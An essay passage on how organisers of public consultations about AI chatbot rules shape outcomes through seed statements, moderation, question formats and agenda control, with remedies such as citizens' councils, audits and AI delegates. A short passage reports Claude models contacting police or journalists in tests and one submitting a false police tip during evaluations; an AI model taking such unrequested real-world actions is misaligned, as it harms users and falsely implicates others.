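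The seeds may also account for some of the overlap between the list and Anthropic's constitution. Huang and colleagues found that the list overlapped with the constitution in roughly half of its concepts, which could suggest that the public shares the company's values. But the first example in their 2023 announcement, the principle about human rights, is weak evidence of independent agreement because it came from a seed that the team had based on Anthropic's constitution. Only five principles came from such seeds, so the seeds probably explain only a small part of the overlap.

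The organisers' seed statements also supplied the examples of disagreement. Huang and colleagues give two examples of "conflicting public statements" that the two opinion groups could not agree on. One puts the common good above individual preferences, and the other puts individual liberty above collective welfare. The public's votes kept both off the list, but the organisers had written them.

### Effects that the final list can't show

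Seeds can also influence what participants write. The exercise opened with only 21 statements, all of them seeds, so the first person to propose a rule had to vote on every seed first. Later participants read that person's rule and others written under the same conditions, so a seed could affect the discussion long after most participants had stopped seeing it. All 21 seeds began with "The AI should" or "The AI shouldn't", and none was about what the company itself should do.

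The controversial seeds may have affected the list even though they did not reach it. Statements that divide people do the most to separate the opinion groups, and a rule needed high agreement in both groups to reach the list. Seeds about marginalised communities or free speech could therefore have influenced how people were grouped, and so which other statements passed.

Nobody seems to have tested these effects with an experiment. Gelauff's study comes closest and gives some support to Huang and colleagues. All but one of its 119 conversations had seeds, with a median of 23, so the 21 in the Anthropic exercise was an ordinary number. Seeds made up 17.6% of the statements in the median conversation, compared with about 8% of those left after moderation in Anthropic's. Seeds also tend to be less popular than participants' own statements. A majority agreed with 70.1% of opening seeds and 84.2%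 of participants' statements.

These figures can't show what participants would have written after reading different seeds. Organisers may write divisive statements on purpose, and participants may copy the tone of statements that have done well. An organiser could test this by running two conversations at once with different seeds and assigning people to them at random. Until someone does, the claim of "no material difference" is too confident. The seeds' direct effect, which is easy to see in the list, was modest, but their effect on what people thought to propose could be anywhere from trivial to large.

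### What counted as relevant

CIP moderated the exercise alone, using criteria that it and Anthropic had set in advance. It removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant, badly phrased or technically infeasible, and those about the product's capabilities rather than the values it should have. Where possible, the team rewrote statements instead of deleting them, changing "Never sexually harass", for example, to "The AI should never sexually harass users".

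About three quarters of the statements submitted in 2023 did not get through moderation. In the conversations Gelauff studied, organisers rejected about 45% of participants' statements and never ruled on another 17%. The higher rate in 2023 doesn't prove that the moderators were too strict, since a thousand people answering the same question will often repeat one another. Gelauff also found that statements organisers later removed had drawn more passes than comparable ones, but not significantly more disagreement, which suggests that moderators mostly remove statements people find unclear or irrelevant. However, Polis doesn't tell participants whether a moderator has accepted their statement, so someone whose main concern was removed would not know to object.

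One statement the moderators removed was "The AI should report illegal activity". Huang and colleagues explain that the model could not report anything, so the statement was unsuitable as a training principle. This was true in 2023, because the model could only write text. Training it to prefer replies that "report" a crime might have taught it to pretend that it had called the police.

The moderators let through a statement about learning from mistakes, which became the principle "Choose the response that most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". When the researchers asked the model trained on the public's list whether it could learn new things, it replied "Absolutely!" and described becoming smarter with more data. The model trained on Anthropic's list correctly replied that its knowledge would not change with new experiences. The feasibility rule was therefore sensible, but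 the moderators did not apply it consistently.

Under the rule, the topics the public could raise also depended on what the technology could do that year. In a May 2025 safety report, Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Opus 4, sometimes contacted the police or journalists in tests where it had tools such as email, saw serious wrongdoing by its users and had instructions to take initiative. In October 2026 the company disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In one case that July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders.

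The false tip was an error, not an attempt to follow a rule about reporting crime, but it shows that a Claude model can now contact the police. The public's list offers little guidance on when it should. Under that list, the model should be as law-abiding as possible and should not encourage unlawful acts or invade privacy, but these rules don't settle what to do about a user who seems to be stealing from an employer.

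Participants might well have rejected the statement about reporting crime, perhaps because they worried about false accusations, but a vote either way would have been useful two years later. The moderators had good reason to keep the statement out of the training, but they could have let the public discuss it and vote on it first, then excluded it with a note that the model could not yet follow it.

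### Agree, disagree or pass

Participants in 2023 could respond to a statement only by agreeing, disagreeing or passing. Someone who wanted a chatbot to report threats of murder but not tax evasion could not express this by voting on "The AI should report illegal activity". Passing lowered a statement's consensus score as much as disagreeing did, because the score counted only the probability of an "agree" vote. If 85% of each group agreed, the score would be 0.7225, just below the cut-off of 0.723, whether everyone else passed or disagreed.

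This format also tends to produce agreement. People can easily agree with a short, general statement such as "AI should be respectful", especially when they don't have to choose between it and another good thing. In Gelauff's collection of Polis conversations, which covered many subjects and countries, 81.7% of statements drew more agreement than disagreement. Huang and colleagues found little polarisation and suggested that public participation in AI might transcend partisan divides, but agreement this common on Polis doesn't show that Americans are unusually united about chatbots.

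### Lists and blank spaces

In *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser compared closed questions, which offer a list of answers, with open questions, which people answer in their own words. In one experiment, they asked Americans what was most important for children to learn to prepare them for life. When people were given a list that included "to think for themselves", 61.5% chose it, but only 4.6% gave an answer of that kind without a list.

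A list of prewritten statements shows which of the organiser's ideas people prefer, while an open question shows what people think of for themselves. Open answers aren't necessarily closer to what people believe, because people may leave out something that seems too obvious to mention.

Letting people give other answers does little to close this gap. Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott (1987), in *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion*, asked people to name the most important problem facing the United States. One version of the question listed four problems that people rarely mention unprompted: the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion and pollution. People who got this version were told they could name a different problem, but 60% picked one of the four, compared with 2.4% of people who were asked without a list.

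A seed statement works much like an item on such a list. Most people will agree that a chatbot shouldn't endorse slavery, but their agreement doesn't show that they would have put this among their 75 most important rules. Similarly, OpenAI gave its participants in 2025 six ready-made criteria, to which they could add their own. Schuman and Presser advised asking an open question first and building the list from the answers.

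### Whom should the car kill?

The largest public exercise on machine ethics had an even more limited format. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, collected 40 million decisions from millions of people in 233 countries and territories. Their website showed a driverless car about to have a fatal accident, and visitors chose the better of two outcomes. The characters in the accident differed in age, sex, social status and other respects. The results suggested that people want cars to save some kinds of people over others, such as the young over the old.

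Visitors to the Moral Machine could not answer that the car should ignore differences such as age. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, added that answer. They asked, for example, whether cars should save children over elderly people, save elderly people over children, or treat their lives equally. Equal treatment was the most common answer to seven of their eight questions, the exception being whether to save more people rather than fewer. Bigman and Gray concluded that the apparent preference for unequal treatment came from how the Moral Machine posed the choice.

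Suppose 70% of people want the car to treat the child and the elderly person equally, 25% want it to save the child and 5% want it to save the elderly person. If the 70% have to pick one and do so at random, about 60% of all answers will favour the child and 40% the elderly person. The organiser could then report a clear preference for saving the young, though most people wanted the car to ignore age.

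Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) replied in the same issue of *Nature*. They contrasted Bigman and Gray's separate questions about general policy with their own scenarios, which varied nine features at once and needed a very large number of responses. Both sets of findings can be true. A person may think that no manufacturer should program a car to take age into account, and still save the child when there are only two options. The third option, "Treat their lives equally", is not neutral either, because the phrase is attractive and some people may choose it to avoid an unpleasant decision.

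The better format depends on what the answers are for. Forcing a choice can be useful for studying moral intuitions, because it shows which way people lean when they have to decide. But someone writing a rule for cars needs to know whether people want age to count at all. A German government ethics commission ruled out considering individual characteristics in such accidents, an answer that visitors to the Moral Machine could not give.

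The choice of characters also matters. In Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, the transport researcher Noah Goodall objected that the public had recommended some unethical actions, "such as prioritizing dogs over criminals". But the researchers had put dogs and criminals on the road and made visitors choose between them, so the public had not proposed this rule itself.

Asking people to rank a chatbot's replies can hide the fact that they find every reply unacceptable. If all four replies to a suicidal user are bad, one of them still ranks first. An organiser could give a random half of the participants an extra option, "none of these is acceptable", and count how many choose it.

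## Who should choose the questions

Companies usually consult the public both to gather information and to get people to accept the resulting rules as legitimate. Steingrüber and Baum trace the need for legitimacy to moral disagreement. Nobody can prove which values are correct, so a company can't justify its chatbot's rules by showing that they are right. Supporters of public participation hope to justify the rules politically instead, on the grounds that the people affected had a say.

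An organiser's control of the questions may undermine that justification. The argument has four premises:

1. The organiser offers the result as the public's view.
2. The choice of questions affects the result.
3. The organiser makes that choice without answering to the public.
4. A decision is the public's own only if the public controls its agenda.

If all four are true, the result lacks the authority that the organiser claims for it.

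The fourth premise comes from Robert Dahl's *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). Dahl argued that in a democratic process the people must have final control of the agenda, as well as equal votes, a chance to speak and a chance to learn about the issues. He imagined Philip of Macedon defeating Athens and taking foreign and military policy away from its assembly. The citizens still meet and vote as equals, but they can no longer decide some of the matters that affect them most.

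### Advice, small effects and disclosure

Many organisers could reject the first premise, because they claim only to be asking for advice. OpenAI, for example, decided for itself which changes to the Model Spec to adopt after its 2025 exercise. This is a good defence for an organiser who reports only what a thousand people thought of certain prompts, but a weaker one for the 2023 exercise, whose result Anthropic published as a "public constitution" and which CIP described as the public directing a model's behaviour. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic also used one of the clauses to train a model that it released.

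How much the organiser's control over the questions matters depends on why the company wanted participation. Steingrüber and Baum distinguish two reasons. The first is that participation may produce better rules, in which case the organiser's control is a problem only if it makes the rules worse. The second is that participation may make it legitimate for a company to impose rules on people who never agreed to them. If the organiser relies on this reason, its control is a problem even if the rules turn out well, because the participants had no say in which questions they were deciding.

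The second premise may be true of only some choices. In the 2023 exercise, the seed statements had only a modest direct effect on the final list, while studies of question wording have found effects ranging from zero to 45 percentage points. An organiser can therefore fairly ask critics which choice they mean. But the organiser is the one claiming the public's authority and can test the effect fairly cheaply, so it seems reasonable to expect the organiser to test it.

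Organisers can answer the third premise by pointing out that they disclose their choices. Anthropic and CIP published their seed statements, and OpenAI named some of the subjects it was leaving out of its 2023 grants. Disclosure is valuable because most criticisms of these exercises would be impossible without it. But being answerable also means that someone can demand a reason and get the choice changed. OpenAI can ignore a reader who says it should have asked about the distribution of AI's benefits.

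### Someone has to ask first

The fourth premise seems to lead to an infinite regress. If a company lets a panel choose the questions for its next exercise, somebody still has to decide who sits on the panel and put a question to it, such as "What should we ask people about AI?" A second panel could make those choices, but somebody would have to set that panel's agenda too. If a decision is legitimate only when the public has controlled every earlier choice, no election or referendum has ever been legitimate.

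Dahl's version of the requirement avoids this. He wanted the people to have final control of the agenda, but allowed them to delegate it as long as they could take it back. So an organiser can begin by asking how cautious a chatbot should be about health, provided that participants can say they would rather discuss what the company does with their medical details, and that the organiser then has to take this up.

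Control can also be shared or checked. Participants might choose half the questions, or the organiser might choose them all while outsiders test whether other questions would have changed the result. A more modest fourth premise would be that a decision is the public's own to the extent that the public can change or check its agenda. This would support a more modest conclusion, that an organiser with sole, unchecked control can report what people answered but can't claim that the public has settled how the chatbot should behave.

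Another objection is that Dahl was writing mainly about governments, and people who dislike a chatbot can stop using it. Steingrüber and Baum also leave open whether a chatbot's rules can coerce its users at all. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that a company has most reason to hand over a decision when the decision harms or benefits third parties, people can't easily opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the expense of a democratic process. A chatbot's tone hardly meets these conditions. The safety standard for releasing a powerful model probably meets all three, since a dangerous release could harm people who have never used the model. By this test, companies have mostly consulted the public on the subjects where the public has the weakest claim to control the agenda.

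### Grading control of the remit

Ovadya and colleagues also offer a scale, the Democracy Levels, that measures how much power over a decision has moved from a single authority, such as a company, to a democratic process. They took the idea from the levels of automation for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the democratic process does | Who controls the remit |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company |
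| L1 | Gives advice | The company, which also decides when to ask |
| L2 | Makes a decision that takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance | The company |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The company |
| L4 | Starts automatically when a set condition is met, such as the planned deployment of a new model | Both sides know the subject in advance, and the company can't avoid it |
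| L5 | Also decides when and how to hold later processes | Democratic bodies |

A company can therefore reach L3, where it must obey the public's decision, while still choosing every question. It starts to give up control of the agenda only at L4.

The main AI exercises are far below that. Ovadya and colleagues place Meta's forums at L1 and say that the 2023 Anthropic exercise arguably reached it too. Anthropic could have reached L2 by setting in advance how it would edit the public's statements and which it would accept. Among bodies set up by technology companies, they rate Meta's Oversight Board highest. The board reviews decisions about posts on Meta's platforms. Its rulings on individual posts are at L4, but its advice on policy is at L1, and Meta did not design the board to represent the public.

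A higher level is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that a company with a poorly designed process could bind itself to a bad decision. They also describe an imaginary British assembly in which 100 people, chosen by lot, spend 60 hours on the risks of AI persuasion. They admit that even there the organisers shape the agenda at the start, which limits how well it represents the public.

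One weakness of the scale is that it combines control over the agenda and power to bind the authority in a single ranking. Citizens can control the agenda without any power to bind the authority, as they do in eastern Belgium.

### Agendas set by citizens

The German-speaking Community of Belgium, also called Ostbelgien, has its own parliament, with powers over health and education. In 2019 the parliament set up a permanent Citizens' Council of 24 people to choose subjects for temporary citizens' assemblies. Council members are drawn by lot from former assembly members, so they already know how the process works, according to Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026). Anyone in the community can propose a subject. Each assembly then words its own question and chooses which experts to hear, as *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact* explains. Citizens there control the subject,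 the wording and part of the briefing. In most AI exercises, organisers control all three.

The assemblies' recommendations don't bind the parliament, but it has to debate them, and a committee has to explain any rejections. The first four assemblies dealt with care, inclusive education, housing and digitalisation. The parliament adopted 41 of their recommendations, some in modified form. The assembly on care made 14 recommendations, and the government later raised pay in the sector by about 12% on average and created scholarships for student nurses. In 2022, another assembly proposed a partial ban on smartphones in schools. A later group argued for a total ban, which took effect in 2025.

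Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, who have observed the process from the start, report on its first five years in *The Ostbelgien Model* (2025). They think the council's power to set the agenda and follow up on recommendations is the main reason citizens feel the process belongs to them. It is hard to say whether the citizens' choices led to different laws, because no comparable region had assemblies on subjects chosen by politicians, and a parliament might well have picked care and housing itself.

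The model's history also shows that such control is hard to keep. At first, a member of the public needed 100 signatures to propose a subject, but few proposals got that many, so the parliament dropped the requirement. It also changed the law so that at least one subject must come from its own Bureau, where the political groups settle the parliamentary agenda. The parliament had a good reason, since it wanted advice on matters it was about to decide, but Velghe and colleagues say that the parliament's influence over the agenda needs watching. The model's main drawback is the workload. The original plan was for one to three assemblies a year, but staff and council members couldn't follow up on so many recommendations at once, and the law now provides for about one a year.

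Paris has had a permanent assembly of 100 residents, chosen by lot, since 2021. In 2023 its members split into two groups, according to DemocracyNext's *How a permanent Citizens' Assembly in Paris passed a bill into law*. One group would write a bill on policing, homelessness or advertising in public spaces, three subjects that the mayor and her executive had suggested. The other could work on any subject but would produce only recommendations. The assembly chose homelessness for the bill and greening the city for the recommendations. The city council passed the bill in July 2024.

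The assembly therefore had the most power over the law where it had the least say in choosing the subject. The city also kept some influence over the content. The group on homelessness made 43 recommendations, then worked with city officials to reduce them to 20 measures by merging some and discarding others. The whole process took 4 plenary meetings, 16 half-day workshops, 7 site visits and 3 drafting sessions. At €50 per half-day, paying 40 people for the workshops alone would cost €32,000.

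The next assembly chose the public's power to make decisions as its subject, from four proposals. Its members call this "the mandate of all mandates" in *De nouveaux pouvoirs pour décider des Parisiennes et Parisiens* (Assemblée citoyenne de Paris, 2025). One of their 20 measures would let residents suggest subjects for the city's public votes. The executive would still choose, but it would have to publish its reasons. Companies could easily copy this arrangement. They would keep control of the remit, but would have to explain in public why they had passed over, for example, a popular proposal about the use of personal data.

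An AI company could also copy the Belgian council. OpenAI returned to many of its 2025 participants for a follow-up study, so it could presumably recruit 24 of them to choose the next subject. It would need to pay and brief them, and people from one exercise might not represent users in other countries. The company would also have to accept subjects it would rather avoid, or at least explain each refusal.

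### Letting people add to the list

A wiki survey is a cheaper way to share control. People vote on a list of items and can add their own for others to vote on. The Collective Intelligence Project used one in its June 2023 exercise on AI risks. The organisers hoped the ranked list would influence how companies test models and decide whether to release them, though OpenAI had not promised to act on it.

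The organisers didn't leave everything to participants. *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* (Andresen, 2023) reports a discussion in which Divya Siddarth, one of the project's founders, said that members of the public can't be expected to design tests for models. Her co-founder Saffron Huang said that companies should take account of people's specific worries, but that experts know what they can plausibly test. On this view, the public chooses which dangers to test for and experts choose how to measure them. This division seems sensible, but it lets experts leave out, without saying so, any worry that nobody knows how to test. Publishing a list of these worries would at least show what had been left out.

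Anthropic's 2023 exercise was also a wiki survey, and participants supplied most of the final list. But the organisers wrote the request for rules, and nobody could vote to change it. Wiki surveys also require a lot of moderation, which shifts much of the control over the agenda from the people who write the opening list to the people who decide what can be added to it.

### Auditing a set of questions

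An organiser who has to choose a few questions from many proposals would benefit from a way to measure whether the choice is fair. *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) presents one for Deliberative Polls, in which groups of about ten people discuss an issue and propose questions for a panel of experts. The experts have time for only 5 to 15 questions, and a moderator usually chooses them.

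Their measure uses an idea from voting theory called justified representation. If *n* people share *k* places on a list, any group of at least *n*/*k* people who want the same thing should get something they value. Suppose 100 people each propose a question about chatbots, and the experts can answer five. Any 20 people who want the same thing then deserve a question. The moderator chooses five questions about accuracy and tone, but 25 people want to ask how long the company keeps their conversations. On a scale from 0 to 1, each of the 25 values that question at 0.8 or more, and none of them values any of the chosen questions above 0.4. The moderator's selection fails the test because it leaves out a group of more than 20.

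Formally, a set of questions *W* fails if there is a group *S* of at least *n*/*k* people and a proposed question *q* such that

$$\min_{i\in S}u_i(q)>\max_{i\in S}\,\max_{w\in W}u_i(w)$$

Here *u*ᵢ(*q*) is how much person *i* values question *q*. The left side is the lowest value anyone in the group gives the missing question, and the right side is the highest value anyone in the group gives any question on the list.

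De and colleagues turn this into a score by finding the largest overlooked group, of size *c*, and dividing it by the size needed to deserve a question:

$$\alpha=\frac{c}{n/k}$$

Lower scores are better, and a set passes if its score is below 1. The group of 25 gives a score of 25/20, or 1.25. If only 15 people had wanted to ask about stored conversations, the score would be 0.75 and the set would pass, although it would still leave out their question.

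The researchers applied the measure to 12 past sessions, eight about reforming American democracy and four from Meta's forums on AI. They compared the moderators' choices with three alternatives. The first was a random selection of participants' questions. The second was chosen by an algorithm that searched participants' questions for the set with the lowest possible score. The third was written by the language model GPT-4o, which read all the proposals and produced 100 new sets of questions per session. The averages below come from the researchers' results for each session.

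| How the questions were chosen | Average score | Sessions with a score of 1 or more |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.25 | 12 of 12 |
| By the moderator | 1.10 | 6 of 12 |
| By GPT-4o, average of 100 sets | 0.82 | 3 of 12 |
| By GPT-4o, best of 100 sets | 0.44 | None |
| By the algorithm | 0.37 | None |

The moderators did better than chance in nine sessions but failed in half of them. The worst score, 2.23, came from a session of Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots. About 27 people were enough to deserve a question in that session, but the people behind roughly 60 of the 293 proposed questions would all have preferred one particular question to any the experts heard. Three of the researchers were affiliated with Meta, so they had no obvious reason to make its forums look bad.

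The algorithm searched for the lowest score on the same measure that the researchers then used to judge it, so its win means less than it seems to. The same is true of the best of GPT-4o's 100 sets. A fairer comparison is between the moderators and the average AI-written set, which did better in 10 of the 12 sessions, though only slightly in some. The moderators may also have had other aims, such as choosing questions that the experts could answer clearly.

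The best AI-written set beat the algorithm's in three sessions, tied with it in three and lost in six, including all four Meta sessions. AI-written questions tend to read more smoothly, but De and colleagues point out that using people's own questions may earn more trust. Participants can recognise their own question among those chosen, or see that another participant's chosen question was close to theirs.

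The researchers estimated how much each participant valued a question, rather than asking them directly, by using a language model to measure how similar it was to the question that participant had proposed. They checked the similarity measure on pairs of questions from the website Quora that people had labelled as duplicates or not. Given one pair of each kind, it rated the duplicates as more similar about 87% of the time. But a question can be similar to someone's own without interesting them. For example, someone who asks why chatbots refuse so many requests may not want to hear why they refuse so few.

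The audit also doesn't test whether the organisers chose the right subject. It compares the chosen questions with those that participants proposed after reading the organisers' materials and discussing the organisers' subject. A forum about a chatbot's tone could get a perfect score even if tone was the wrong subject. And in this study participants put the questions to experts, whereas the main worry about AI exercises is about the questions that organisers put to participants.

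Organisers could adapt it by first asking recruits which situations they most want the exercise to cover, then auditing the chosen cases against the replies. This would take little computation, so the main drawbacks would be the extra round of questions and the delay. The test would also show how little a short list can guarantee. With three cases and 500 participants, as in Moral Graph Elicitation, a concern would need 167 supporters before the standard protected it, compared with 25 if there were 20 cases.

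### Checks on organisers who keep control

Some remedies leave the choice of questions with the organiser but make it harder to abuse or easier to test. One is to draw cases at random from real conversations, so that nobody picks the individual cases. None of the main exercises has done this, though Kirk and colleagues came close when they let people talk to a model about anything they liked. A random sample would leave out most emergencies. It would also reflect what a chatbot already does. If the chatbot always refuses to discuss legal problems, people will stop asking about them, and the public will see few such cases. To protect users' privacy, staff would have to remove names and other identifying details. This would mean rewriting some messages, so the organiser would again control some of the wording.

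Organisers can also publish the cases they rejected. Huang and colleagues did this in 2023 for at least one statement, about reporting illegal activity, so readers can judge that decision. Explaining why moderators left out each of the more than 850 submissions would take a lot of staff time, and some rejected cases, such as detailed requests for help with a weapon, would be dangerous to publish. An outside reviewer could instead examine a random sample of 50 rejected cases and report how many should have been included. This would not reveal cases that staff never wrote down because they knew a manager would object.

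The most direct check is a split-ballot test of the whole exercise, in which half the participants get questions written by staff and the other half get questions written by outsiders, perhaps including critics of the company. None of the main AI exercises has published such a test, but it needn't cost much more than an ordinary exercise. Splitting 1,000 participants this way raises the margin of error for each set of questions from about three percentage points to a little over four.

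The organiser would still have to decide what to do if the results differed. One cautious policy is to adopt only the rules that win enough support under both sets of questions. But this shortens the public's list, and the company's own rules stay in force on anything the list doesn't cover. A company that liked its existing rules could therefore benefit from disagreement between the two halves. It could avoid this by reporting the disputed rules separately and asking a smaller group to discuss them.

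### AI delegates

All of these remedies take time, so some researchers want AI agents to take part on people's behalf. Anthis and colleagues tried this in 2026, but the researchers still chose the six topics and the priorities that the agents argued over. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform that goes further. Each user's agent interviews them and keeps a written memory of their views. The agent regularly looks through the open discussions, joins those it judges it has enough information about, and submits an opinion for the user. The agents can also write proposals for a joint statement, and they rank one another's proposals to choose a winner.

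This does take some power away from organisers, since no one at the platform has to write the possible answers. It could also cover many more subjects than a citizens' panel, because agents don't have to give up free time to take part. By the time of the report, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions.

But much of the power to set the agenda has only moved to whoever designs the interview, who can influence which subjects each person gets a say in. An agent joins a discussion if its memory seems to cover the subject, and its memory depends largely on what it asked the user in the interview. If it never asked about work, it may stay out of a discussion about jobs, and the user may not know that the discussion took place.

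The language model may also replace the user's views with its own habits. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions that agents had written without consulting their users began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". On average, such opinions were more alike than those written after an interview on the specific topic, though there were only 33 of those. Users could correct their agents at any time, so in Dahl's terms they had delegated control and could take it back, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through one of the platform's own agents ever revised one.

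Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should help people deliberate instead of doing it for them. They support, for example, a program that identifies which sides of an issue a group has neglected and suggests questions about them. People could ignore the suggestions, so this seems safer than letting AI deliberate for them. But a program that identifies what a group has overlooked still has some power over the agenda. They also cite evidence that AI summaries under-represent minority views and change with the order of the contributions, so the program might miss the same concerns as the organiser.

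Delegates would be easier to trust if they gave users a list of the discussions they had skipped and asked whether any mattered. But users would have to read the list, and the low rate of corrections on HABERMOLT suggests that many wouldn't.
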